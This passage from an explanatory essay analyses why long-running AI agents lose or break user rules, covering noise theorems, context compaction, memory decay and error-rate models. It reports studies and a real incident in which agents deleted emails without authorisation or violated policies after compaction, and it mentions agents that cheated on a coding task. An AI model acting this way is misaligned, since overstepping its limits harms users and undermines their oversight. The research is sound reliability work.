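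Counting modulo 3 kept failing even without the added vector. In one version the median accuracy at position 512 was 0.00, while guessing would give about 0.33. Random drift would have brought accuracy down to the level of guessing, so a score of zero suggests drift in a consistent direction. This is probably because the network has to learn a rotation of exactly 120 degrees. If it learns 120.1 degrees, after 600 turns in the same direction its state is 60 degrees off, halfway to the wrong answer. Parity avoids this because two reflections in the same mirror return the state to its starting point, whatever the angle of the mirror. Howe leaves open why the tasks with more objects also avoid it.

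Large language models can't simply drop the added vector, since Howe notes that in such models it carries content.

### Forgetting too much and changing too slowly

The opposite approach is to make all errors shrink. In *The Cost of Long Memory*, Song (2026) studied recurrent networks in which the difference between any two states is multiplied by at most a fixed factor $\rho < 1$ at every step. The influence of an input from $j$ steps ago is then at most a constant times $\rho^{\,j-1}$. With $\rho = 0.99$, an input from 1,000 steps ago has at most about 0.004% of the influence of the latest one.

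Song examined how this limits prediction when the target depends on the distant past. Suppose the true influence of an input falls as $1/j^2$, much more slowly than any exponential. To reduce the prediction error a thousandfold, the network must bring $\rho$ roughly ten times closer to 1, where almost nothing shrinks. Song proves that this is necessary but not that it is sufficient. A trained state-space model (the affine family that includes Mamba) left 1.1% of the variation unexplained for a slowly fading target of this general kind, compared with 0.0007% for a target that faded at the network's own rate.

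These results concern networks with a single well, which always lose a rule eventually. A network with two wells is outside Song's theorem because its states converge only within each well. For the same reason, the tanh networks Chung and colleagues tested can shrink an error without losing the symbolic state.

Sometimes a state also has to change. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that tracks a hidden setting from one noisy reading per step, where the setting occasionally switches. An agent would face a similar task if its user could lift or restore a rule without saying so clearly. The network's state is a single number, the logarithm of the odds in favour of one setting. If the setting switches with probability 1/256 per step, an ideal observer never carries more than about 5.5 from one step to the next, because the setting may have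 just switched. The ideal update is therefore *saturating*, meaning that it levels off.

Without that limit, an affine update keeps accumulating evidence. After a long period without a switch, its state is close to 256. When the setting switches, it typically needs about 90 steps to change sides, whereas the ideal observer needs only a few. Wen and colleagues ran it for 2,048 steps and measured an average error of 5.53 nats relative to the ideal observer. (A nat is a unit of information, and answering "50–50" every time would give an error of at most 0.69.) Two saturating updates, one with a smooth limit and one with a sharp limit, stayed accurate. The affine update failed because it changed its state too slowly, not because it forgot, which shows that restoration can help a network change its state as well as keep it.

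The same pattern appeared, less clearly, in trained networks. Wen and colleagues trained a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and small Mamba models on short sequences, then tested them on sequences of up to 2,048 steps. A network passed if it closed at least half the gap between a simple state-space model and the smooth saturating update. The GRU passed at four of the six switching rates, a stack of two Mamba blocks passed at two, and a single block passed at none.

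In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), linear recurrent networks learned to track the state of Python programs from traces, and Transformers did not. But when the input leaves it uncertain which transition occurred, exact tracking requires a nonlinear rescaling step. Without that step, some inputs make the network's state shrink exponentially.

Wen and colleagues also prove that two updates can move increasingly far apart internally while their predictions become the same, because both are very confident in the same answer. Measurements of internal error therefore call for caution, since a large error inside a network is harmful only if it reaches the output. This supports Chung and colleagues' decision to measure $q(t)$ through the readout.

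Networks trained to remember a continuous quantity can develop separate wells that the task does not call for. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, trained networks to track an angle as it rotated. GRUs and LSTMs mostly divided the circle into stable points separated by ridges. Gu and colleagues treat this as a defect, which it is for remembering an angle but not for remembering a two-valued rule.

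Their own network, which divides each unit's activity by a measure of overall activity, learned a much flatter memory. On a second task, which required holding an angle with no further input, almost all of its states were neutral, with very little push in any direction. This fits Chung and colleagues' finding that rescaling a state does not by itself create wells.

### Affine layers in large models

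Large models use affine layers because they are fast to train. When the update depends only on the input, a computer can combine many steps in parallel, but a state-dependent update normally can't be computed until the previous state is known. Chung and colleagues point to recent methods for training nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel, which may weaken this trade-off.

Kimi Linear, a 2025 language model architecture, interleaves affine layers, called KDA, with attention layers. Chung and colleagues tested small networks built only from KDA layers. These networks reached 1,000 on parity, but with one layer they could not learn $C_6$ or $S_3$, and with two they reached only 100 and 200, respectively. The results may reveal little about the full design, since they did not test any hybrid with attention layers. Attention layers can look up earlier text directly, so an error in an affine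 layer need not be permanent.

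## Whether the noise theorem applies to agents that keep a written record

A noisy recurrent network loses information about its first symbol because noise reaches everything it carries forward. A language-model agent also carries text forward, so the same limit may not apply to it. Liao (2026) argues in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* that a similar limit does apply. *Autoregressive* models produce one token at a time, each based on the text so far. Liao claims that a single uninterrupted chain of these steps must become unreliable beyond a certain length, even in a task with no alternative paths to search.

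### Liao's stability limit

Let $G$ be a fact with two possible values. For Liao it is whether a conclusion is correct, but it could equally be whether the user told the agent to ask before deleting anything. The *decision advantage* $\rho_t$ measures how well an ideal observer could work out $G$ from the system's state at step $t$. If both values are equally likely beforehand and the observer errs with probability $P_e(t)$, then

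$$\rho_t = 1 - 2P_e(t).$$

An advantage of 1 means certainty, and 0 means the observer can only guess.

Liao lists four assumptions. The state has finite precision, random disturbances enter at every step, the system follows one path without backtracking or outside resets, and no outside signal fully removes the accumulated uncertainty. The proof itself rests on a further assumption, contraction, with each step multiplying the distance between any two pasts by at most a fixed factor $\eta < 1$. (Doeblin's condition guarantees this in a noisy network, with $\eta = 1 - c$.) It follows that after $L$ steps

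$$\rho(L) \le \rho_0\, e^{-\gamma L}, \qquad \gamma = -\ln \eta,$$

and the advantage must have fallen to a chosen threshold $\tau$ by step

$$L^* = \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln \frac{\rho_0}{\tau}.$$

If $\eta = 0.99$, $\rho_0 = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.1$, then $\gamma$ is about 0.01005, $\ln 9$ is about 2.197, and $L^*$ is about 219 steps. After that many steps, an observer who could identify $G$ 95% of the time at the start can do so at most 55% of the time. To keep the advantage above the threshold for 10,000 steps, $\eta$ would have to be at least 0.99978.

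The four listed assumptions don't imply contraction. The unit described earlier, which triples its value, clips it and then adds noise of at most 0.5, can satisfy all four. Yet a unit that starts at 1 and one that starts at −1 never reach the same state, so $\eta = 1$ and the bit lasts for ever. Liao acknowledges that the paper assumes contraction without deriving it, and leaves tools and external memory, which most agents have, outside its scope.

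### What Liao's experiments can show

In one of Liao's three sets of experiments, a simulated agent has to find a single correct sequence of actions, and any mistake ends the attempt. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, random guessing takes about a million attempts on average. If recognisable landmarks divide the sequence into four parts that the agent can solve separately, the average falls to about 128. This result concerns search over many attempts, and Liao states in the appendix that such results do not address the stability of a single run.

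In another design, which removes the search, a system moves along a line from 0 to $L$, and noise sometimes reverses a step or repeats the previous action backwards. Liao describes this set-up but gives no results for it. Reversals alone would only slow the system down. If one step in ten went backwards, the system would still advance 0.8 places per step on average and cover 1,000 places in about 1,250 steps.

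The remaining experiments use real language models, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o, to explore rooms in the text game TextWorld. One agent follows the model's choices. The other also resets periodically and avoids repeating moves within a segment. It explored more rooms and backtracked less. But Liao stored the model's answer for each combination of room and available actions and reused it each time, so an agent that returns to a room with the same options gets the same answer and can easily go in circles. The model never has to work from a growing text, so the experiments can't show whether a long text degrades its reasoning.

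### A record that never contracts

Suppose an agent only adds text to the end of its record. If two records start with different tokens, those first tokens will still differ however many tokens the agent adds and however randomly it picks them. The distance between the two records is therefore 1 at every step. The smallest factor that fits Liao's assumption is then $\eta = 1$, which makes $\gamma$ zero and leaves no finite $L^*$. Doeblin's condition also fails, because no state is reachable from both records.

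The noise theorem therefore doesn't limit how long the agent with the backups can keep its rule, as long as the full record survives.

A Transformer computes its internal activity for each new token from the record, reusing only stored results from earlier tokens. A disturbance during one step can therefore affect later steps only by changing a token or one of those stored results. This applies even if the relevant state is the model's internal activity rather than the text, as a defender of the theorem might argue.

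The model's reading of the record can degrade. Let $a_t$ be the probability that the agent asks before deleting at step $t$, and let $b_t$ be the same probability if only the rule were removed from the record. The difference $a_t - b_t$ is the rule's influence on the agent. This influence may well shrink as the text grows, but the theorem does not imply that it shrinks by a fixed factor, and it can recover. If the user writes "check what I told you at the start" at step 9,200, a model with the full record can find the rule. A system whose state had contracted could not, because the user's message contains no information about the rule.

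Such a question, if it doesn't mention deletion, would help distinguish the noise view from the dropped-rule view in a real agent. Liao suggests estimating $\eta$ by fitting an exponential curve to measured performance, but this would not distinguish them, because a model that reads its record less and less well could produce the same curve without losing any tokens.

### Where randomness enters

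Noise, most obviously from sampling, can still change what the agent does with its record. A model that gives a 0.1% probability to deleting without asking will do so about once in every 1,000 such decisions. That risk is the same at step 9,200 as at step 100 if the model reads the rule equally well at both.

Rounding is a subtler source. Computers store most of a model's numbers with only a few significant digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example: adding $10^{20}$ to 0.1 and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

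In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same problems at temperature 0, which involves no sampling, on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size (how many requests the hardware handles together). With a common 16-bit number format, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these combinations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both variations disappeared on that test.

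The runs diverged where two tokens were nearly tied. In one example, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Rounding had moved each probability by about three points, enough to reverse their order.

When the gap between the two most likely tokens is wider, choosing a token at temperature 0 removes the rounding error. Suppose the best token has a probability of 60%, the next has 30%, and rounding shifts each by 0.1 percentage points. The model still picks the best token, so the record contains the same whole number as it would with perfect arithmetic. Choosing a token is therefore a form of restoration, and the gap sets its margin. Sampling weakens this restoration, because a shift of 0.1 percentage points can then change the chosen token about once in 1,000 draws, even if the gap is wide.

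If the error does change the token, the same mechanism makes the mistake permanent. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and by the end there were 80 different texts. Both birthplaces are correct, so this split did no harm. But an agent could also write the wrong folder name, or wrongly note that the user has approved a clean-up. The record would then contain both the original rule and the false note, and the agent would read both from then on. It could add a correction, but it couldn't remove the note from an append-only record.

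Rounding errors can also survive in the *key-value cache*, where a model stores results from earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared generation with and without this cache in three open models using 16-bit numbers. Every pair of outputs differed somewhere, even at temperature 0, and 32-bit numbers removed the differences. Errors stay in the cache once written, but the relative error was about 0.036% whatever the length of the text, so it didn't build up. An agent can also discard the cache and recompute it from the tokens.

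This kind of noise is also avoidable. Thinking Machines traced the variation mainly to batch size, which changes with the number of other people using the server. After they made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds instead of 26. Other fixes are partial. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes one that adds little computation and brings outputs at different precisions closer together without making them identical. An agent with batch-independent calculations and temperature 0 has no internal noise, but it could still break its rule by misreading it or preferring a rival goal.

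### Compaction can bring the limit back

Compaction overwrites the record, so the argument from append-only text no longer applies. Suppose each compaction keeps a rule with probability $s$, and a summary without the rule looks the same as if the user had never given it. After $k$ compactions, the distance between the two pasts is

$$s^k.$$

This is contraction with $\eta = s$, counted in compactions instead of steps. If $s = 0.9$, Liao's formula with the same $\rho_0$ and $\tau$ as before gives a limit of about 21 compactions.

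If the agent with the backups adds 500 tokens per step, it produces 5 million tokens in 10,000 steps. Compacting every 160,000 tokens means about 31 compactions, and the rule has a 4% chance of surviving them all. Compacting every 380,000 tokens means about 13 compactions, which raises the chance to 25%.

Liao recommends dividing long reasoning into segments and having the system consolidate or compress its state between them. But an agent with a written record can lose a rule at those points. There is also some evidence that cutting the context can reduce success more generally. Vaughan's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* describes a 2026 study by Shubhra Mittal of nine models and 10,664 runs. The log-odds of success fell faster with task length when models had a restricted context (a slope of −0.69) than when they had the full one (−0.44).

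Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, counted how many rules survive repeated compaction. Their agents had to recreate a command-line program under three rules, stated once in the first message: no copying the original, no using the internet and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to record constraints that should persist.

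Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to each summary building on the previous one, with nothing to restore a rule once it is lost. However, more rules survive than a simple $s^k$ would predict. About 69% survived the first compaction, and at that rate fewer than 3% would survive ten, but about 36% did. Differences between models may also account for part of the rise. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold, so the later averages may come mostly from the models that drop more rules.

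The damage is easy to miss because the agents can recover most other information from their files. Compacting more or less often did not measurably change the task scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the user's requirements for what to build, but about 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. The instruction "Ask before deleting anything" resembles the kinds that summaries lose most often.

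An agent that has lost a rule may break it for some other reason. The agents in the programming task began cheating before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain why they started. Chen (2026) tested the causal link more directly in *Governance Decay*. Each session began with a policy, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and ended with a request that would break it. With the full text in context, none of the seven models broke the policy. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of sessions, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

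Chen then edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model broke the policy in 60% of runs when the summary omitted the policy, and in none when Chen restored it. For the five company-specific policies, GLM-5.1 broke the policy in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. Compaction did not increase violations of policies in the system message, because it left that message intact.

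Chen deliberately made the compaction severe. When the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of policies that survived fell from 88% to 23%. The full-text comparison with GLM-5.1 also used only about 5,900 tokens, too few to show whether a model would still follow the policy in a very long record.

### The deleted inbox

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on the case of Summer Yue's email. They gave an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b tools to list, read and delete emails, and told it to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until instructed. Once the text passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it and sent the agent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

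The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing from the summary (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the instruction survived (8%). The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of "continue", so they were not fully independent.

Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. A failure to store the rule can't explain those 13, because the rule was in the latest message. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. A summary like that drops the rule and gives the agent a new goal that conflicts with it.

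In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations, and the methods they tried kept 17% of the instructions on average. Two of the methods, which don't use a language model to write a summary, kept almost none and lowered the average. Results for GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the material. Many of the conversations were artificial, since the researchers had joined dozens of separate ones together. But even for instructions that occurred naturally in coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%.

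Retention was highest for short texts, and at 10,000 tokens it reached about 90% in the best cases. The agent with the backups may therefore benefit less from waiting longer between compactions than the earlier calculation suggests, because each compaction would summarise more text and might be more likely to drop the rule.

These experiments make Yue's explanation plausible, but they can't confirm it. The published accounts also disagree about the damage. Goldman wrote in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Fortune, 2026) that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number of deleted emails in the hundreds, in a summary marked as AI-generated. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails, and attributes the compaction explanation to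 Yue.

Another possible cause is an instruction that told the agent to act on its own initiative. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find before the incident, but said she might have missed something. A screenshot reproduced by Willison shows the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old" in the agent's commands. That comment could result from a summary that kept the clean-up task but left out its condition, or from a leftover instruction to be proactive. Investigators would need the summary the agent was working from to tell which explanation is right.

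### Memories that agents rewrite

Many agents also keep a memory between sessions, and how they store it determines whether they can gradually lose facts. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested ten memory systems with six models in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. In the main experiments, the agents worked through 50 sessions and answered questions about earlier facts at ten checkpoints, starting at session 8.

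Memories that a model repeatedly rewrote sometimes lost most of their facts. By session 50, a simple running summary had lost 88% of the facts when GPT-4o mini wrote it and 56% when GPT-6 Luna did. When the model managed its own notes, GPT-4o mini lost 76%, GPT-6 Luna 9% and Claude Haiku 5.5 only 1%. This supports the correction view, since a careful writer can copy a fact from one version to the next almost without loss. For example, a rule with a 99.9% chance of surviving each compaction has about a 97% chance of surviving 31 of them.

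Systems that stored the original passages and searched them when needed lost no facts, but they still became less accurate. For the simplest of these systems, accuracy on facts still in the store fell by 29 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model, because similar passages displaced the right one in the search results. The agents seldom said that they didn't know and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. One would expect these errors if the record does not contract but becomes harder to read.

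Keeping everything also keeps outdated facts. When a value had changed, the same system gave an old version in 54% to 69% of cases. An agent with such a memory might keep asking its user before every deletion even after the user had lifted that rule.

Zhu and colleagues tested facts such as budgets and schedules, not prohibitions, and most of their questions named the fact they wanted. Accuracy was lower when a task depended on a fact without naming it, such as a request to write to "my gym". The agent faces a similar difficulty with the backups, because a full disk doesn't prompt it to search its memory for a rule about deletion.

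### Fixed windows and hidden states

In theory, the theorem's conditions also hold again for an agent that keeps only its latest $N$ tokens. Such an agent has finitely many possible states. If every token always has some chance of coming next, any window of text can follow any other after $N$ steps, as in Rabin's "actual automata". No rule can then last for ever, even if the agent keeps copying it forward.

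This proven limit has no practical importance. Suppose there are 100,000 possible tokens, each with a probability of at least one in ten billion at every step, and the window holds 100,000 tokens. The guaranteed contraction constant is then only $10^{-500{,}000}$ per window. Many sampling methods give unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero, which removes that guarantee. In practice, the rule is lost when it leaves the window, unless the agent restates it first.

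Recurrent layers are more vulnerable to noise because a model built only from them cannot look back at earlier tokens. Its numerical state has to carry the rule through all the text that follows it, and affine layers cannot correct an error in that state. If the software resends the entire prompt each turn, the model recomputes its state from scratch, but that state still has to preserve the rule through one pass over the whole record.

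A similar risk would arise if a model reasoned by passing lists of numbers from step to step instead of writing words. Because it would never round its intermediate results to tokens, small errors could accumulate unless the model had learned attractors of its own. A rule that existed only in those numbers would be as vulnerable as the first symbol in a noisy recurrent network. If the user's instructions stayed in the context as text, the drift could affect the model's reasoning about the rule but not the rule itself.

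## How the error rate changes as a task gets longer

An agent that still has its rule can break it at any step, so the outcome of a long task depends on how the risk per step changes. The *hazard rate* is the chance that an agent makes an error at a given step if it has made none before. The three views of why long tasks go wrong predict different patterns of error.

| Error rate | What the marble does | Which view predicts it |
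|---|---|---|
| Constant | It sits in a well that only a rare giant jolt can throw it out of | Correction view, if restoration works but the noise has wide support |
| Rising | It wanders along a flat track or slides down a tilted one | Noise view; correction view, if nothing removes small errors; dropped-rule view, if bad examples or rival arguments pile up in the record |
| Settling at a level | It wanders until its position no longer depends on where it started, or rocks about the bottom of a well | Noise view at a high level, correction view at a low one |
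| Falling after repair | Something carries it back over the ridge to the right well | Correction view |

An error rate can level off either because the agent has lost the rule or because its state keeps returning to the rule, so we need to know the level to tell which has happened. An agent that has completely lost the rule breaks it as often as one that never received it, just as the marble on a flat track with walls ends up on the wrong side half the time. If the agent's state keeps returning to the rule, its error rate should level off far below that of an agent that never received the rule.

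### The arithmetic of constant errors

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before. The chance that it gets $n$ steps right in a row is

$$\text{success} = p^n.$$

Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At $p = 0.99$ the 50% horizon is about 69 steps, and at $p = 0.999$ it is about 693. The noise theorem also gave 69 steps for $c = 0.01$, because contraction likewise multiplies by 0.99 at every step. Requiring higher reliability makes the horizon much shorter. An agent with $p = 0.999$ can do only 10 steps with 99% reliability, and to do 10,000 steps with that reliability it could make only about one error per million steps.

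Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this arithmetic in a 2023 talk to argue that models which write one token at a time must fail on long outputs. The argument assumes that each step fails independently and at the same rate, and that the model never corrects an error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same assumptions for its own analysis.

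Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times longer, though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. They also tested whether the error rate per step is constant.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no plan and no outside knowledge, so it can fail only in carrying out the instructions.

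All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counts as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes don't automatically lower accuracy on later turns.

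To find out why accuracy falls as a task gets longer, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduces it. This drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning, even in the largest models.

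The scoring could exaggerate the effect, because a model that corrected a wrong total would lose the point. This seems unlikely to matter much here, since the models had to answer immediately and could hardly have re-added 100 numbers.

Self-conditioning can't explain a model's *first* error, because until then the context contains none of the model's own errors. Something else, such as the growing text, must account for the 15-turn horizon. After the first error, self-conditioning makes further errors more likely. If the agent with the backups made one unapproved deletion, for example, it would be more likely to make another.

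Qwen3 models that "think" (write out reasoning before they answer) showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains these models to get the task right rather than produce the most likely continuation of the text. The software also removes earlier reasoning from the context, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. In models without thinking, removing the history reduced self-conditioning, but asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve it.

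Thinking may not fix the problem as fully outside this task. In the trading runs of Menon and colleagues, it did not reliably stop models from continuing an inherited drift. Also, a model keeping a running total can safely ignore most of its history, but an agent has to look back to find a rule from step 0.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. Among the thinking models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made roughly one error in 10,000 steps. However, a model can add numbers in any order and in groups, so the 2,176 steps may not each depend on the one before.

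### Collapse within sixteen steps

Shubhra Mittal concludes that success does fall as $p^n$, after testing nine models on four kinds of task. In three, a model tracked account balances, followed a variable through reassignments, or applied a series of edits to a short text. In the fourth, an agent had to follow a hidden chain for a set number of hops, using a tool to inspect each node and learn which one came next.

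A $p^n$ curve fit better than both a sudden drop and a straight line in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, though the best of these three shapes could still fit poorly. This table shows the success rates of six models on the hidden chain. The last column is the square of the success rate at 8 hops, which is what $p^n$ predicts for 16 hops.

| Model | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops | 16 hops if $p^n$ holds |
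|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% | 2% |

The performance of several of these models drops suddenly as the number of hops grows. Qwen2.5-72B does well up to 8 hops and then drops much further than a constant error rate allows, and GPT-4o mini also drops too sharply for a constant rate between 4 and 8 hops. Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 hops than at 4, which no constant error rate can explain. The rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs, but chance would seldom produce gaps as large as those in the first two rows.

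Mittal found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Part of this drop may come from earlier mistakes being carried forward rather than from a rising error rate. One wrong edit to a text makes every later version wrong, even if the model applies all the later edits correctly.

Mittal's forecasts don't follow $p^n$ either. With the study's average per-step reliability of 0.61, success at 8 steps would be $0.61^8$, or about 2%. Mittal projects 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100. Those figures look like averages that combine models that almost never err on a task with others that fail immediately.

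Averaging in this way can hide a constant error rate. If half of all tasks have a 10% risk of failure per step and the other half have a 0.1% risk, the hazard rate across all tasks starts at about 5%. By step 50, nearly all the risky tasks have failed, and the hazard rate among the survivors has fallen by a factor of more than 30, to 0.15%, although the risk within each task never changed.

When Mittal gave a model all the operations in a single message, success fell with length about as steeply as when they came one per turn, though from a lower starting point. The back-and-forth of a conversation is therefore not the main reason long tasks are hard. The steeper decline with a restricted context may be due more to lost information than to the length of the text, since the restriction also removed some of the agent's own earlier work.

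### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift stops growing and settles at a level. They compare a model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which serves as the standard of correct behaviour. Their measure, $D_t$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They describe its movement from one turn to the next as

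$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t,$$

where $g$ is a systematic push, $\eta_t$ is bounded noise and $\delta_t$ is the effect of any reminder. If $g$ pushes $D_t$ down when it is high and up when it is low, $D_t$ will hover around an equilibrium, like a marble in a well.

In two experiments, divergence did not keep climbing as the conversations went on. In the first, models rewrote a passage over eight turns. They had to use exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words, while the user increasingly asked for a chatty style and personal anecdotes. In the second, models played the customers of a shop or an airline and had to stick to a fixed goal.

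To estimate the equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in divergence at each turn:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t + \text{noise}.$$

They take a negative slope $b$ as evidence of a restoring force, and $-a/b$ as the equilibrium. But a negative slope also appears when there is nothing to restore. Suppose the divergence at each turn is a constant $\mu$ plus fresh random noise $\varepsilon_t$, with nothing carried over from the turn before. Then

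$$D_{t+1} - D_t = \mu - D_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Independent noise would give a fitted line with a slope of −1 that explains half of the variation. The rewriting task without reminders matched this almost exactly, with a slope of −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B, and each line explained 49% of the variation.

The runs are also very short, with eight turns and therefore only seven changes. Each line seems to be fitted to seven points, since the rank correlations that Dongre and colleagues report are all values that seven pairs of numbers can produce. In a series this short, even a pure random walk tends to give a clearly negative slope.

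Reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. The customer experiment gives better evidence that reminders help. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

These results are evidence against a collapse within eight turns, but they can't rule out slower drift, which could easily ruin a task of 10,000 steps. A constant error rate can also be dangerous. An agent that breaks its rule on 1% of turns, with no drift, has a 50% horizon of only 69 turns.

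### Horizons measured in hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the task length at which a curve fitted to the model's results predicts that it will succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

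A time horizon measures task difficulty, and METR warns that it is not the length of time an agent can work alone. It also differs from a horizon measured in steps because METR scores the outcome, so an agent can make any number of errors and still succeed if it fixes them before the end.

Time horizons grew quickly in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. Since May 2026, METR has marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to *METR's Updated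 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

The exact numbers are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Horizons on everyday work may also be far shorter than those on METR's benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on the benchmark with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

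### The half-life model and its withdrawal

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. This is the $p^n$ model with human minutes in place of steps. If $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$2^{-t/h},$$

so $h$ works like the half-life of a radioactive atom.

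Ord gave up this model in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits Gus Hamilton with a better analysis, which uses the Weibull distribution and so lets the hazard rate change:

$$2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

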